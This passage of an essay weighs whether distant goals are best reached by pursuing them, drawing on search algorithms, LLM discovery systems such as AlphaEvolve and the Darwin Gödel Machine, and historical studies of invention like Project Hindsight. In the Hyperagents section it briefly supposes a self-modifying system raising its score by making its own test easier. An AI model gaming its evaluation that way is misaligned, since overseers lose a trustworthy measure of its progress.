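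Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023), in *Objectives Are All You Need*, applied the method to deceptive problems, including the knight's tour, in which a chess knight has to visit each of the 64 squares exactly once. A tour of 63 squares may look nothing like a complete one, so the length of the tour is a misleading score. Boldi and colleagues divided the board into regions and counted the squares visited in each. With 16 or 64 regions, lexicase selection found longer tours than MAP-Elites, averaged over ten runs.

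In a version of Lehman and Stanley's maze, Boldi and colleagues divided the reward for moving closer to the exit according to where in the maze the robot earned it. The search that used the undivided reward failed, but every search that used a divided reward reached the exit faster than MAP-Elites did. Lehman and Stanley had famously said that we must be willing to abandon our highest goals, and Boldi and colleagues replace "abandon" with "decompose."

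The maze result suggests that distance to the exit can be a useful guide, even though it leads robots into dead ends when the search adds it up over the whole run. Splitting the distance into parts lets the search keep robots that do well in one region and badly in another, and some of these turn out to be stepping stones.

### Who knows what to store?

Every method in this section needs someone to decide which differences between candidates matter. An archive needs features, Go-Explore needs a way of grouping screens, and lexicase selection needs a score that can be split into useful parts. In 2017, Meyerson and Miikkulainen called the automatic choice of a behaviour description an open problem, though they noted early progress. A description that is too crude leaves the search stuck, as with the first-bit archive, and one that is too fine creates too many cells to help. Ten yes-or-no features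 make 1,024 cells, but thirty make more than a billion.

Nobody may know which features distinguish a stepping stone from a finding that is merely interesting when the goal is as distant as a cure for cancer. The proofs don't help, because each starts from a description that fits the problem. Stanley and Lehman are right that a fixed goal doesn't supply that knowledge. A laboratory that keeps its goal but builds an archive around the wrong features could search for decades without getting any closer.

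Splitting the score sometimes reduces the knowledge required. Boldi and colleagues also divided the maze reward by time, for example by counting each quarter of a run as a separate test. This method doesn't require knowing the maze's layout. It worked about as well as dividing by place when the aim was to reach the exit, but less well when the aim was to fill the whole maze with different robots. Dividing by time also requires a score that accumulates during the attempt. A long drug trial that shows only at the end whether patients are cured may not provide one.

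Novelty search needs a description too, so giving up the goal wouldn't supply one. Lehman and Stanley could answer that people don't need a written description, because they can recognise something interesting when they see it. That may well be the best guide available when nobody knows the route. But a laboratory can use its chemists' sense of what is interesting to decide which compounds to keep, while still testing them against the same disease.

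## What do recent AI discovery systems keep fixed?

The best-known AI discovery systems of 2025 and 2026 mostly keep a success test fixed while they search. The exceptions keep a survival rule or a written instruction fixed instead. Nearly everything else can change, including the candidates, the intermediate targets and sometimes the tasks. Most of these systems use a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on huge amounts of text and code, to propose candidates, so they start with far more knowledge than the maze robots had.

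### AlphaEvolve and its evaluator

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improves computer programs. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain in *AlphaEvolve*, the user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs a candidate and returns one or more scores. The system then repeats four steps:

1. Take a parent program from a database, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. Ask an LLM to suggest changes to the parent.
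3. Run the changed program through the evaluator.
4. Store it in the database with its scores.

AlphaEvolve's database borrows from MAP-Elites and from methods that evolve several populations separately, so a program doesn't have to be the best to stay available. In Novikov and colleagues' diagram of the system, a human handles the "What?" and AlphaEvolve handles the "How?"

The intermediate targets vary widely. For many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for a solution, and each program gets a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far. Early programs tend to make large gains on crude solutions, while later ones specialise in fine adjustments. Novikov and colleagues also found that scoring programs on several measures often improved results on the main measure, perhaps because it gave the LLM more varied examples. Lexicase selection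 gets its variety in a similar way.

Novikov and colleagues tested how much evolution contributes by giving the LLM the same initial program every time. They report significantly worse results on both problems they tried, averaged over three runs. But this version can't build on any earlier program, good or bad, so the test doesn't isolate the value of keeping programs that score poorly.

*CodeEvolve* (2025), which presents an open-source system of the same kind, comes closer by adding a simpler form of evolution to the comparison. In packing 32 circles into a square, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's result. With 26 circles, the simpler version needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the full one. Further tests identified the MAP-Elites archive as one of the main factors in beating AlphaEvolve. This fits the narrow conclusion, since the archive helped a search whose goal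 never changed.

### Much simpler searches do nearly as well

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) casts doubt on how much of this machinery is necessary. It compares ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two very simple methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, giving each method a budget of $20 per problem. Repeated sampling asks an LLM to solve the problem from scratch many times and takes the best answer. Sequential sampling works in rounds, and in each round the LLM sees a random selection of the previous round's programs that ran without errors, regardless of their scores.

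| Problem | Better if | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Repeated sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Heilbronn triangles | higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Packing 26 circles | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
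| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems and AlphaEvolve on four, although AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget. Repeated sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four.

Neither simple method uses the score to decide what to build on. Both use it only to pick a winner at the end, so it is a success test and not a search signal. Their good results therefore support the narrow conclusion. But the results fit poorly with the emphasis on stepping stones, because repeated sampling builds on nothing and still does respectably. The goal also remains in the prompt, so the LLM writes every program to meet it. Novelty search did not use the goal in any comparable way.

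The kissing number problem is an exception. The goal is to find the largest number of spheres that can touch a central one of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, the record before AlphaEvolve was 592, but the simple methods reached only 438. Gideoni and colleagues note that LLMs often write out the arrangement directly, at least at first, instead of extending a known one. Building up a solution over many steps may matter more here, but AlphaEvolve's larger budget and greater domain knowledge could also explain the gap. An archive alone wasn't enough, since ShinkaEvolve has one and reached only 402.

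*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) argues that these simple methods don't consistently surpass both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve in any domain, and reports that they did worse in the three domains it tested. This weakens any claim that the simple methods are better, but they could still be roughly as good on many problems.

Changing the formulation of a problem made more difference than changing the search method. On the uncertainty inequality, every method lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482 with the same budget. The rewrite changed the space of candidates, which existing systems leave to human experts, but kept the goal of finding the lowest possible bound.

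Experts also revise the scoring. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, describes specialists spending many months finding the constraints and rewards that best guided the system towards valid solutions. So the evaluator is fixed during a run but can change between runs. This doesn't necessarily mean that anyone's final goal changed.

New information can also matter more than a new way of exploring. DeepEvolve, the system in *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025), adds a stage that searches published research for ideas. With the evaluator unchanged, this raised the best score from 2.735 to 2.981 on a circle-packing task and from 0.797 to 0.815 on a molecular property prediction task. Without the research stage, the molecule search stopped improving after one generation.

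### Training on the problem itself

Some systems optimize the score more aggressively by training the LLM on the problem while they search. EvoTune, presented in *Algorithm Discovery With LLMs* (2025), updates the LLM according to how well its programs score. The paper compares EvoTune with FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, which uses evolution without training. EvoTune's 50 best programs had a consistently better average score than FunSearch's after 9,600, 16,000 and 22,400 programs, and its lead usually grew as the search went on.

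If the score had been badly deceptive, more training on it should have made the search worse. The scores for these problems evidently guided the search in roughly the right direction, at least for an LLM that could already program. EvoTune also kept its evolutionary search, so the comparison gives little evidence about what training would achieve without stored programs.

TTT-Discover, a 2026 system, also adapts its LLM during the search, using experience from that search. *CodeEvolve* reports that ThetaEvolve, an earlier system for learning on open problems, reached a bound of 1.50313 on a problem in analysis, compared with 1.50316 for AlphaEvolve (lower is better). The improvement is tiny, but it came from working directly on a problem chosen in advance.

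Training the LLM may not be the best use of effort, however. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* proposes a method that changes only the program and leaves the LLM alone, and reports that it beat methods that alter the LLM's weights. These methods differ in which part of the system they change, but they all keep the evaluator fixed.

### A program that rewrites itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps an archive of coding agents that edit their own code. It starts with one simple agent, an LLM with tools for running commands and editing files. At each step, an agent from the archive analyzes its own results on a coding benchmark, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code to make a new agent. The new agent is then tested on the benchmark and joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

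An agent is more likely to become a parent if it has a high score and few working offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance of being chosen. Over 80 rounds, the best agents went from solving 20.0% to 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, which uses real Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The LLM stayed the same, so the gains came from the code around it. The benchmarks and the rules for running the archive also stayed the same.

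Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran a version without the archive, in which each agent builds on the most recent one. The full system did significantly better, and they conclude that the archive is essential for sustained gains.

In this comparison, the version without an archive always builds on the latest agent, even if that agent is worse than the one before. The result therefore shows the harm of being unable to undo a bad change. To test directly whether selecting by score misleads the search, as the argument against objectives claims, one would compare the archive with a version that always builds on the highest-scoring agent.

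This system used a fixed procedure, written by people, to turn test results into suggestions for improvement. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduced a successor that lets agents edit that procedure too. They tested the successor on coding, reviewing papers, designing rewards for robots and grading mathematical solutions. Versions without the archive, or without self-improvement, made "little to no progress".

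Zhang, Zhao and colleagues describe open-endedness as continual invention without a fixed objective, yet they kept the LLM, the tasks and the evaluation fixed. In their main experiments they also fixed the method for choosing parents, though they report preliminary work on letting the system change it. They say a fully self-referential system should in principle be able to modify its evaluation too. Such a system could raise its score by making the test easier, so people would still need a separate standard to tell whether it had improved.

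### When the tasks and rewards change

A few systems change what counts as success for individual candidates. In OMNI and its successor OMNI-EPIC, new tasks keep arriving, and an AI model replaces human judgement about which are interesting. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls their approach "human-aligned interestingness". The aim of finding tasks that people would consider interesting stays the same as the tasks change. If the model and its instructions also stay the same, its standard of interest is fixed in practice, even if its choices vary. That standard may be narrow, as it was for some of the models in the rebuilt Picbreeder.

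Google DeepMind's *Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026) goes further by evolving the rewards. It pairs each reward, a short program that scores behaviour, with a policy trained to maximise it, then scores every policy on every reward. A pair survives only if its policy does better on the pair's reward than random behaviour and every other policy in the population. For example, if a policy trained to crawl gets 6 points for crawling but one trained to run gets 7 points for crawling, the crawling pair dies out.

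One LLM, the Planner, uses the surviving pairs to choose what kind of behaviour to try next, and another writes a new reward program for it. In one simulated world, this led a two-legged "cheetah" to gallop backwards. In a card-playing world with no built-in task, the early rewards were for sorting cards, and later ones were for patterns involving prime numbers and divisibility.

Bolouri and colleagues compared Habitats with two versions that lacked the Planner. One mutated the surviving rewards directly, and the other wrote new rewards independently of the old ones. To measure diversity, they list each policy's scores on all the rewards, scaled from 0 to 1, and compare the lists f and g of every pair of policies:

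diversity = average over all pairs of [1 − (f · g) / (|f| |g|)]

The distance between two policies is 0 if they have the same pattern of scores and 1 if each scores only where the other gets nothing. Quality is a policy's average scaled score on its own reward. The figures are averages over four simulated worlds, with three runs in each.

| Method | Final diversity | Final quality |
|---|---|---|
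| Habitats | 0.3825 | 0.8533 |
| Direct mutation of rewards | 0.2180 | 0.8222 |
| Independent rewards | 0.1552 | 0.7471 |

Habitats ended with about 1.8 times the diversity of direct mutation and 2.5 times that of independent rewards. But its Planner is given the diversity score, and the other methods have no Planner. Habitats may have produced more diversity partly because the Planner could optimize for it, which would be a success for pursuing an objective. Each method's diversity also depends on the rewards it invented, so the three figures aren't on a common scale.

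Bolouri and colleagues ran a better test on ten card tasks that they chose before evolution began and did not use during it. They froze 15 surviving policies from each method and trained a controller to switch among them. After 10,000 practice episodes, the Habitats policies won 61.7% of comparisons with policies trained from scratch on each task for 20,000 episodes. Policies from direct mutation won 53.3%, and those from independent rewards won 46.7%.

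The test gives the middle conclusion some support, because a search that did not aim at those tasks produced behaviours useful for them. Unlike the Picbreeder targets, the tasks were not picked from what the search had already found. However, the count of practice episodes leaves out the effort of evolving the policies, which is worthwhile only across several tasks. Someone looking for a single cure knows the one objective they want, and Bolouri and colleagues consider ordinary training appropriate in that case.

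The choice of LLM also had a large effect on diversity. In the card world, Gemini 4 Argon reached a diversity of 0.796, 62% higher than Gemini 3.5 Flash and 110% higher than the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash. All three produced policies of nearly perfect quality. Newer models didn't always produce more varied results in the rebuilt Picbreeder either.

### An agent told to choose its own tasks

A simpler approach is to ask an LLM agent to choose its own tasks. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, gave an agent tools for reading and writing files, a memory that lasted between runs and an instruction to be curious. When no user supplied a task, the agent had to invent one.

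The agent solved its own tasks well but chose them poorly. It made a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs for checking square numbers, all common exercises in LLM training data. It didn't explore its files unless the prompt encouraged it to, and even then it often reread the same ones. It also forgot to record finished tasks and then gave itself the same tasks again. Asking it to store each task with the action and the outcome gave the most varied results.

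Nachkov and colleagues used a small model with about four billion parameters and report observations without scores, so this is weak evidence about what stronger agents would do. They suggest that the model had probably never been trained to generate tasks. The agent's failure does show that leaving the choice of task open isn't enough to produce new tasks. They point out that the agent's goals always stay within the limits of its implementation and system prompt, even when the prompt asks for something as vague as creative impact.

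The table shows where each system allows change.

| System | What stays fixed | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | The evaluator during a run | Programs and the best solution to improve on |
| Sequential sampling | The problem and its success test | Programs |
| EvoTune and TTT-Discover | The problem and its score | Programs and the LLM's weights |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Benchmark, LLM and archive rules | The agent's code |
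| Hyperagents | Tasks, evaluation and LLM | The agent's code and its method of self-improvement |
| OMNI and OMNI-EPIC | The aim of finding interesting tasks | Tasks |
| Habitats | Survival rule, training method and simulated world | Rewards, policies and population size |
| Self-tasking agent | System prompt and LLM | Tasks and stored memories |

None of these systems tests the strong conclusion, because each keeps a standard or an instruction that the search can't change. This isn't evidence against the conclusion, because researchers need a measure to report progress, and that alone would make systems without one rare in the literature.

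### Were the mathematical problems already within reach?

Mathematical problems set in advance also avoid the flaw in the Picbreeder comparison. Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 such problems. The system matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it for about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best comparable method, which dates from 1969.

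These results count against any general claim that aiming at a difficult discovery makes the discovery less likely. AlphaEvolve had a specific aim in each case, and it succeeded on the matrix problem after people had made no progress for 56 years.

Stanley and Lehman could reply that the goals were modest in their sense, and much of the evidence supports that reply. To beat a record, a search only has to go one step beyond what somebody else has already found. AlphaEvolve raised the record for the kissing number in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593, and improved a bound on a problem of Paul Erdős from 0.380926 to 0.380924. Finding the exact kissing number would be a much more distant goal. The mathematicians who suggested most of the problems behind the new results also advised on how to formulate them, which removed some of the difficulty before the search began. Where $20 of repeated sampling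 from an LLM gets the same answer, the answer can't have been many steps away for that LLM.

The matrix result is harder to dismiss this way. AlphaEvolve changed its search program through 15 successive mutations, so it did need stepping stones. Still, it had a reliable measure of progress and a well-understood way of describing solutions. A problem can stay open for decades merely because the right search is laborious, so its age is a poor measure of how ambitious it is.

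Formal proofs provide a different kind of test, since a proof checker either accepts a complete proof or rejects it. On its own, this result doesn't indicate how close a failed attempt came. Even so, AI systems were finding proofs of open theorems by 2026, and Gideoni and colleagues report that a very simple method was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding them, in experiments that cost hundreds of dollars each. The guidance must come largely from something other than the checker, most obviously from what the LLM has learned from earlier mathematics.

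A defender of the argument against objectives could reply that this knowledge comes from generations of mathematicians with no common goal, so the 2026 proofs show a direct search succeeding by building on a long undirected one. This seems right, but it gives no reason for the system that finally attempts the theorem to abandon the goal of proving it.

Specialists could help settle the question by listing the steps still missing for each problem before any system attempts it. If success fell sharply as the number of missing steps rose, that would fit Stanley and Lehman's premise. It wouldn't show that the target caused the failures, though, unless a search without a target did better on the same problems.

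### Discoveries that an evaluator might miss

Cao and Yang (2026) point out in *Beyond Fixed Representations* that AI discovery has advanced fastest where results can be checked easily and automatically. Novikov and colleagues make a similar point about AlphaEvolve, which can't take on tasks that need experiments by hand. Its successes therefore come from problems where automatic checking is possible.

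Cao and Yang distinguish two obstacles elsewhere. One is a test that is clear but slow, as when a drug needs years of clinical trials. This lengthens the search but gives no one a reason to drop the goal. The other is that the current test may be unable to measure the value of a new concept, such as entropy or the gene, because the problems that will make it useful don't exist yet.

They propose two conditions for a worthwhile new concept. For a given family of problems, it must shorten the solutions by more than it costs to state:

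length of the concept + total length of solutions with it < total length of solutions without it

It must also make some previously unsolvable problems solvable within the search budget. A fixed test could include both conditions if it covered a broad enough family of problems. The better formulation of the uncertainty inequality is a modest example of a new way of describing candidates that immediately improved the bound, which was already the measure of success.

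Cao and Yang would answer that nobody can list the whole family in advance, since a new concept lets people state problems they couldn't state before. They suggest keeping apparently useless ideas long enough for a use to emerge, and letting the tests develop along with the concepts. That is a good reason to keep ideas that fail the current test, but a search can do that and revise its tests without changing its final goal. Physicists could have kept the aim of understanding nature throughout, even though in 1800 they could not have written down the test that entropy would pass.

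## Were the precursors of great inventions made without the goal in view?

The people who made the precursors of great inventions usually had a goal in mind, but it was often something other than the later invention. Stanley and Lehman's historical argument relies on this difference. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, they offer a "provocative hypothesis": "Almost no prerequisite to any major invention was invented with that invention in mind." If that is true, someone who had cared only about the final invention might have passed over most of what led to it.

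### Tubes, engines and magnetrons

The book's first example is the computer. Early computers needed vacuum tubes, which kingcnut explains were first used by engineers to detect radio signals. Decades later, ENIAC, the first general-purpose programmable computer, contained more than 18,000 of them. Someone in 1900 who wanted to build a computer would have had no obvious reason to work on radio receivers.

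Aircraft similarly depended on engines. According to Erasmatazz (2010), a personal website, the first railway steam engines produced about 3.5 watts per kilogram, too little even for a car, and the earliest internal combustion engines produced only 2.1. Engineers had reasons to improve these figures for railways, ships and cars long before anyone flew. The microwave oven came from the magnetron, a tube that generates microwaves for radar. In 1946, Percy Spencer noticed that a magnetron had melted a chocolate bar in his pocket.

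The people who made these precursors all had goals. The engineers wanted better receivers and lighter engines, and those who developed microwave tubes for radar even had numerical targets. *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), a US Defense Department study, reports that they knew how much more power future radars would need, and argues that this made their research more efficient by ruling out approaches that could never deliver that power.

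The hypothesis also leaves out precursors that people built with the invention in mind. Sir George Cayley had been interested in mechanical flight for more than a decade when he built a small glider with a fixed wing and a tail in 1804, almost a century before the Wright brothers flew. The hypothesis therefore fits the aircraft's engine but not its wings. According to an essay from the University of Houston, the light bulb, the aeroplane and the telephone all existed in earlier forms, and a widely shared desire drove work on each.

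"Almost no prerequisite" is a claim about proportions, which examples can't establish. *The structure of invention* warns that the history of invention shows no universal pattern, since some technologies come from one person on a small budget and others from huge programmes. Researchers have tried to count precursors to find out how common each kind is.

### Project Hindsight and TRACES

The Defense Department began Project Hindsight in the 1960s to find out what it was getting from its spending on research. Teams of specialists compared 20 recent weapons and other pieces of military equipment with the equipment they replaced. The teams traced the technology behind each improvement back to "events", which they defined as a new idea together with the work of testing it. They spent about three months on each system, looked only at work since the Second World War, and recorded 710 events.

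Of these 710 events, 61% had the needs of a specific system as their objective. Sherwin and Isenson, who ran the project, reported in 1967 that a recognised defence need motivated nearly 95% of the events, and that only 0.3%, or about two events, came from undirected science.

The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the basic research in the United States, supported a study with a very different result. The study, TRACES (Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science), came out in 1968.

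| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Innovations | 20 improved military systems | The contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the video tape recorder, magnetic ferrites and matrix isolation |
| How far back | About 20 years | As far as the 1850s |
| "Undirected" work | Research to extend scientific knowledge, with no assigned problem | Research that sought knowledge without special regard for its application |
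| Main result | 0.3% of events were undirected science | About 70% of events were undirected |

The difference in time span explains part of this. In TRACES, undirected research was most common 20 to 30 years before the innovation, a period mostly outside Hindsight's window. The Hindsight report acknowledges that undirected research can take 20 years or more to reach a weapon. It adds that if the teams had counted every use of Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations or Ohm's law, those uses would have far outnumbered the recent events.

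The studies also classified research differently, as a 2019 article on both in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine shows. In TRACES, each team sorted its own events by motive, so a strict team could call research undirected unless it served one specific application. Hindsight defined an event in a way that favoured ideas that someone soon tested, so it could miss older theoretical work. But the number of events in Hindsight fell well before the 20-year limit, so a longer window wouldn't necessarily have closed the gap between the studies.

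Both sponsors had an interest in the answer. The Defense Department wanted useful weapons, and the National Science Foundation had to justify paying for research that had no application in view. Lane (2023), in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, accuses the foundation of using "very unscientific studies" to discredit Hindsight before its results could settle the question. It seems fairer to be cautious about both studies.

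Another difference between the studies gives Stanley and Lehman some support. Hindsight's systems were improvements on existing ones, such as a second version of the Minuteman missile, whereas the innovations in TRACES were new. We would expect this pattern if more ambitious inventions depend more on work done for other reasons. But the studies differ in so many other ways that this is only weak evidence.

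### Goals that failed and still produced stepping stones

Even the 61% in Hindsight doesn't directly contradict the book's hypothesis, because an idea developed for one weapon may be used in another. The best example is the Navaho missile, which never entered service, mainly because ballistic missiles overtook it. But its developers had needed inertial navigation, navigation by the stars, airborne digital computers and liquid-fuelled rocket engines. The Hindsight teams almost always traced the technology of later missiles, aircraft and nuclear submarines back to Navaho or beyond it.

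The Dart antitank missile, which the Army never produced, had a similar effect on a smaller scale. Dart had to be cheap, so some gyroscope engineers switched from improving precision to cutting cost. The Bullpup missile then used the inexpensive gyroscope that resulted.

These cases fit the observation that stepping stones often come from work on something else, but they fit poorly with the claim that specific goals prevent people from finding them. The Navaho missile was not valuable, but its demanding specification led engineers to find valuable solutions to problems they might otherwise have left alone.

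The Hindsight report recommends deliberately starting difficult development projects to stimulate new technology, with little or no commitment at the outset to producing the weapon. The prototype would be an intermediate target, and the department's final goal of greater military capability would stay the same.

### Drugs and research on other diseases

Comroe and Dripps (1976), in *Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science*, asked specialists to choose the ten most important clinical advances in heart and lung medicine over the previous 30 years, then selected 529 key articles behind those advances. In 41% of the articles, the research had no clinical aim when the scientists did it. Comroe and Dripps counted research as clinical if the scientists mentioned even a brief interest in a disease, so the 41% figure is, if anything, too low.

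Two experts might still disagree about which articles were essential. In *From Bedside to Bench*, Grant, Green and Mason (2003) used a more systematic method to revisit the question for newborn care, and put the share of basic research between 2% and 21%. The estimate evidently depends a great deal on the choice of field and method.

More recent studies trace how discoveries made in pursuit of one goal are used for another. *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) linked grants from the US National Institutes of Health to patents by drug and biotechnology companies. About half of the resulting patents were for diseases other than the one the grant targeted.

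*Measuring Exaptation and Its Impact on Innovation, Search, and Problem Solving* (Andriani, Ali and Mastrogiorgio, 2017) examines new uses of existing drugs and classifies about 42% of those uses as exaptations. The term comes from biology, where it means that a trait takes on a function it didn't evolve for, as feathers did when birds began to fly.

Both results are good evidence that a laboratory should look beyond its own field for stepping stones and record finds it can't use. But they aren't evidence that anyone worked without a goal, because the grants were for particular diseases and companies develop a drug with a use in mind.

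### Was the moon already near?

Some directed programmes have reached very ambitious goals, and Apollo is the example people mention most. Stanley and Lehman's side replies that Apollo falls under their exemption for modest goals, because the remaining steps were already near.

The economist John Kay (2021) partly agrees with them in his review of Mariana Mazzucato's book *Mission Economy*. He attributes Apollo's success to a specific and limited objective, well-understood basic science and enough political commitment to make budget overruns almost irrelevant, but adds that the project needed many subsidiary technological developments. Palladium's *The Political Machine Behind the Apollo Program* (2020), which discusses Charles Fishman's history of the programme, says landing a man on the moon was impossible when Kennedy announced the goal in 1961.

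These accounts are compatible, because the physics was known but the machines still had to be developed. The goal was therefore much nearer than a cure for an unexplained disease, but still a long way from "one stepping stone away", which is how the book describes the goals it exempts. If eight years of work on unsolved engineering problems count as one step, the exemption covers many goals that people would call ambitious.

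It is too easy to call a goal near after someone has reached it, so a fairer test would use documents from before the outcome was known. Such documents exist for Apollo. Logsdon describes how NASA committees examined a lunar landing in the years after Sputnik. They disagreed widely about important parts of the problem, but their estimates of the time, money and technical hurdles eventually proved more realistic than the alternatives.

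Historians could use old plans like these, including plans for programmes that failed, instead of asking today's specialists to list missing steps and waiting for the outcome. Readers who didn't know how the programmes turned out would count the steps for which the planners had no method, and the historians would check whether programmes with more of these steps failed more often. They would have to decide in advance how many such steps a "modest" goal may have, so that nobody could change the limit later to exclude an awkward success.

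Project Hindsight shows that plans can be wrong about what knowledge is missing. The Defense Department started work on the Bullpup missile, the Lance missile and the C-141 cargo aircraft after being assured that the necessary knowledge was already available, but the study found that it wasn't. About 41% of the research and technology advances the study traced for Lance came after development had begun. For Minuteman II, another missile, the figure was 60%. Engineers kept the goal and found much of what they needed during development.

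A defender could answer that these were small gaps in a familiar route. The Hindsight report says that each event usually contributed very little by itself, and that large improvements came from combining 100 or 200 of them. The answer is reasonable, but it implies that a goal can be reachable even when nobody could have listed all the steps to it, and Stanley's own criterion for a safe objective doesn't allow that.

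The test would also have to take account of money and luck. Communications of the ACM recounts that Kennedy won the first of several massive increases in NASA's budget in 1961, and that the programme became politically safer after his death. The Space Review argues that later attempts to repeat Kennedy's announcement never matched its success. Returning to the moon after 1969 must have been technically easier than landing there the first time, so missing stepping stones can't explain all of those disappointments.

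Luck mattered more in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Math Blog's *Genius Breakthroughs and the Manhattan Project* quotes Emilio Segrè, a physicist on the project, as saying that all the planning would have come to nothing if a few unpredictable nuclear measurements had been different by a factor of two. This supports Stanley and Lehman's view that nobody can guarantee an ambitious discovery. But the project's leaders set out to build the bomb and succeeded. Apollo and the Manhattan Project are therefore counterexamples to any claim that specific, difficult goals always defeat themselves, though two famous successes don't show how often such goals work.

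### From a society to one searcher

A society with no single goal, such as Picbreeder's users, can consist entirely of people who each have a firm goal. Advice for an individual searcher therefore doesn't follow directly from a society's record.

Hindsight provides figures that help show how large the gap is. Between 1946 and 1963, the Defense Department spent about $10 billion on science and technology, while industry and other federal agencies spent about $6 billion in the same areas. If the source of the money had made no difference, about 40% of the knowledge in the weapons should have come from the others' research. Instead, 95% came from work the department had supported directly or indirectly:

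department: 95 ÷ 10 = 9.5 percentage points per billion dollars

others: 5 ÷ 6 = 0.83 percentage points per billion dollars

By this measure, research was about eleven times as useful to the department when the department paid for it. Some of that advantage may come from secrecy, or from contractors' familiarity with their own work. Still, suppose that a hundred laboratories of equal size each look for a cure for a different disease, and that a laboratory's finds are eleven times as likely to help with its own disease as with any particular other one. For every 11 finds that its own laboratory contributes to a cure, the other 99 laboratories contribute one each:

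share from other laboratories = 99 ÷ (99 + 11) = 90%

A historian would then report that 90% of the stepping stones to each cure came from people who weren't seeking that cure. Yet no laboratory gave up its goal, and each did far more toward curing its own disease than any other laboratory did. The figure is 90% because there are so many other laboratories. So even if the book's hypothesis were true of every major invention, it wouldn't follow that an inventor should stop aiming at one.

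The example does show why a society shouldn't put all its laboratories on the same disease, because it would lose the discoveries that come from pursuing the other 99. So Stanley and Lehman's advice to keep people separate and to fund some projects that experts disagree about makes good sense.

A society seems to benefit from having many directions partly because some people refuse to abandon theirs. In a sample of important scientific contributions in the report Hindsight, other specialists in the field had disagreed sharply about the merit of the approaches that eventually succeeded, and the scientists behind them left their groups and found new funding. The report concludes that every field needs several sources of money.

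History would be a better guide for a single searcher large enough to do the work of a whole field. Such a searcher couldn't rely on outsiders to have different aims, so it would need to pursue many targets itself. The Defense Department came close to this. About 30% of its technological events were general work on things such as transistors, materials and propellants, which the researchers did not tie to one weapon. The department's broad purpose stayed the same throughout.

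### The research that led nowhere

Histories of invention start from successes and work backwards, so they leave out research that led nowhere. The historian Edgerton (2008) makes the related argument that ideas about which technologies mattered most have distorted the standard picture of academic research. That picture features particle physics and molecular biology, which made up only a tiny proportion of twentieth-century academic research, and leaves out chemistry, the largest academic science for most of the century.

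TRACES doesn't report how much effort went into directed and undirected research, and that omission can reverse the lesson of such a study. Suppose that 70% of the precursors to an invention came from undirected research and 30% from directed research. If scientists had divided their effort equally between the two, undirected research would have been 2.3 times as productive. But if 90% of the effort had been undirected, directed research would have been nearly four times as productive.

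Accidental discoveries have the same problem, because the list of happy accidents leaves out earlier observations that came to nothing. kingcnut notes that others had seen microwaves heat things before Spencer, but he was the first to investigate it. Penicillin also needed directed work. Alexander Fleming discovered it by chance but couldn't purify it into a usable drug, and a team led by Howard Florey later did much of that work.

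Directed research has forgotten failures too, so the remedy is to start from all the research in some period and follow it forwards. Li, Azoulay and Sampat (2017) did this in *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* for grants the National Institutes of Health made over 27 years. About 10% of the grants led directly to a patent, and about 30% produced articles that later patents cited. Basic research was about as likely as applied research to be cited in a patent. This count includes the grants that led to no patent, and it favours neither side. But a patent is only a rough sign of value, and even a basic research grant has a stated aim.

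The best evidence for looser direction comes from another study that followed scientists forwards, *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011). It compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists who relied mostly on ordinary government grants. The institute funds people instead of projects, gives them longer to produce results, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. After statistical adjustments, its scientists published 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations, and 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment.

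The institute picks scientists it expects to do well and funds them generously, so the freedom it gives them may not account for the whole difference. The results are still a serious argument against making scientists promise particular findings every few years. But the institute didn't ask anyone to give up a question. A scientist who wants to cure a disease can use the extra time to drop a failing approach and try another while looking for the same cure.

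## If a goal is best reached by not pursuing it, must it be given up?

Long before the robot maze experiments, philosophers wrote about goals that people reach less often when they pursue them. Most concluded that people can keep such a goal without using it to guide their actions, which is an older form of the narrow conclusion. But people can't separate having a goal from acting on it as cleanly as an algorithm can, and some may have to forget a goal to reach it.

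### Happiness, tennis and sleep

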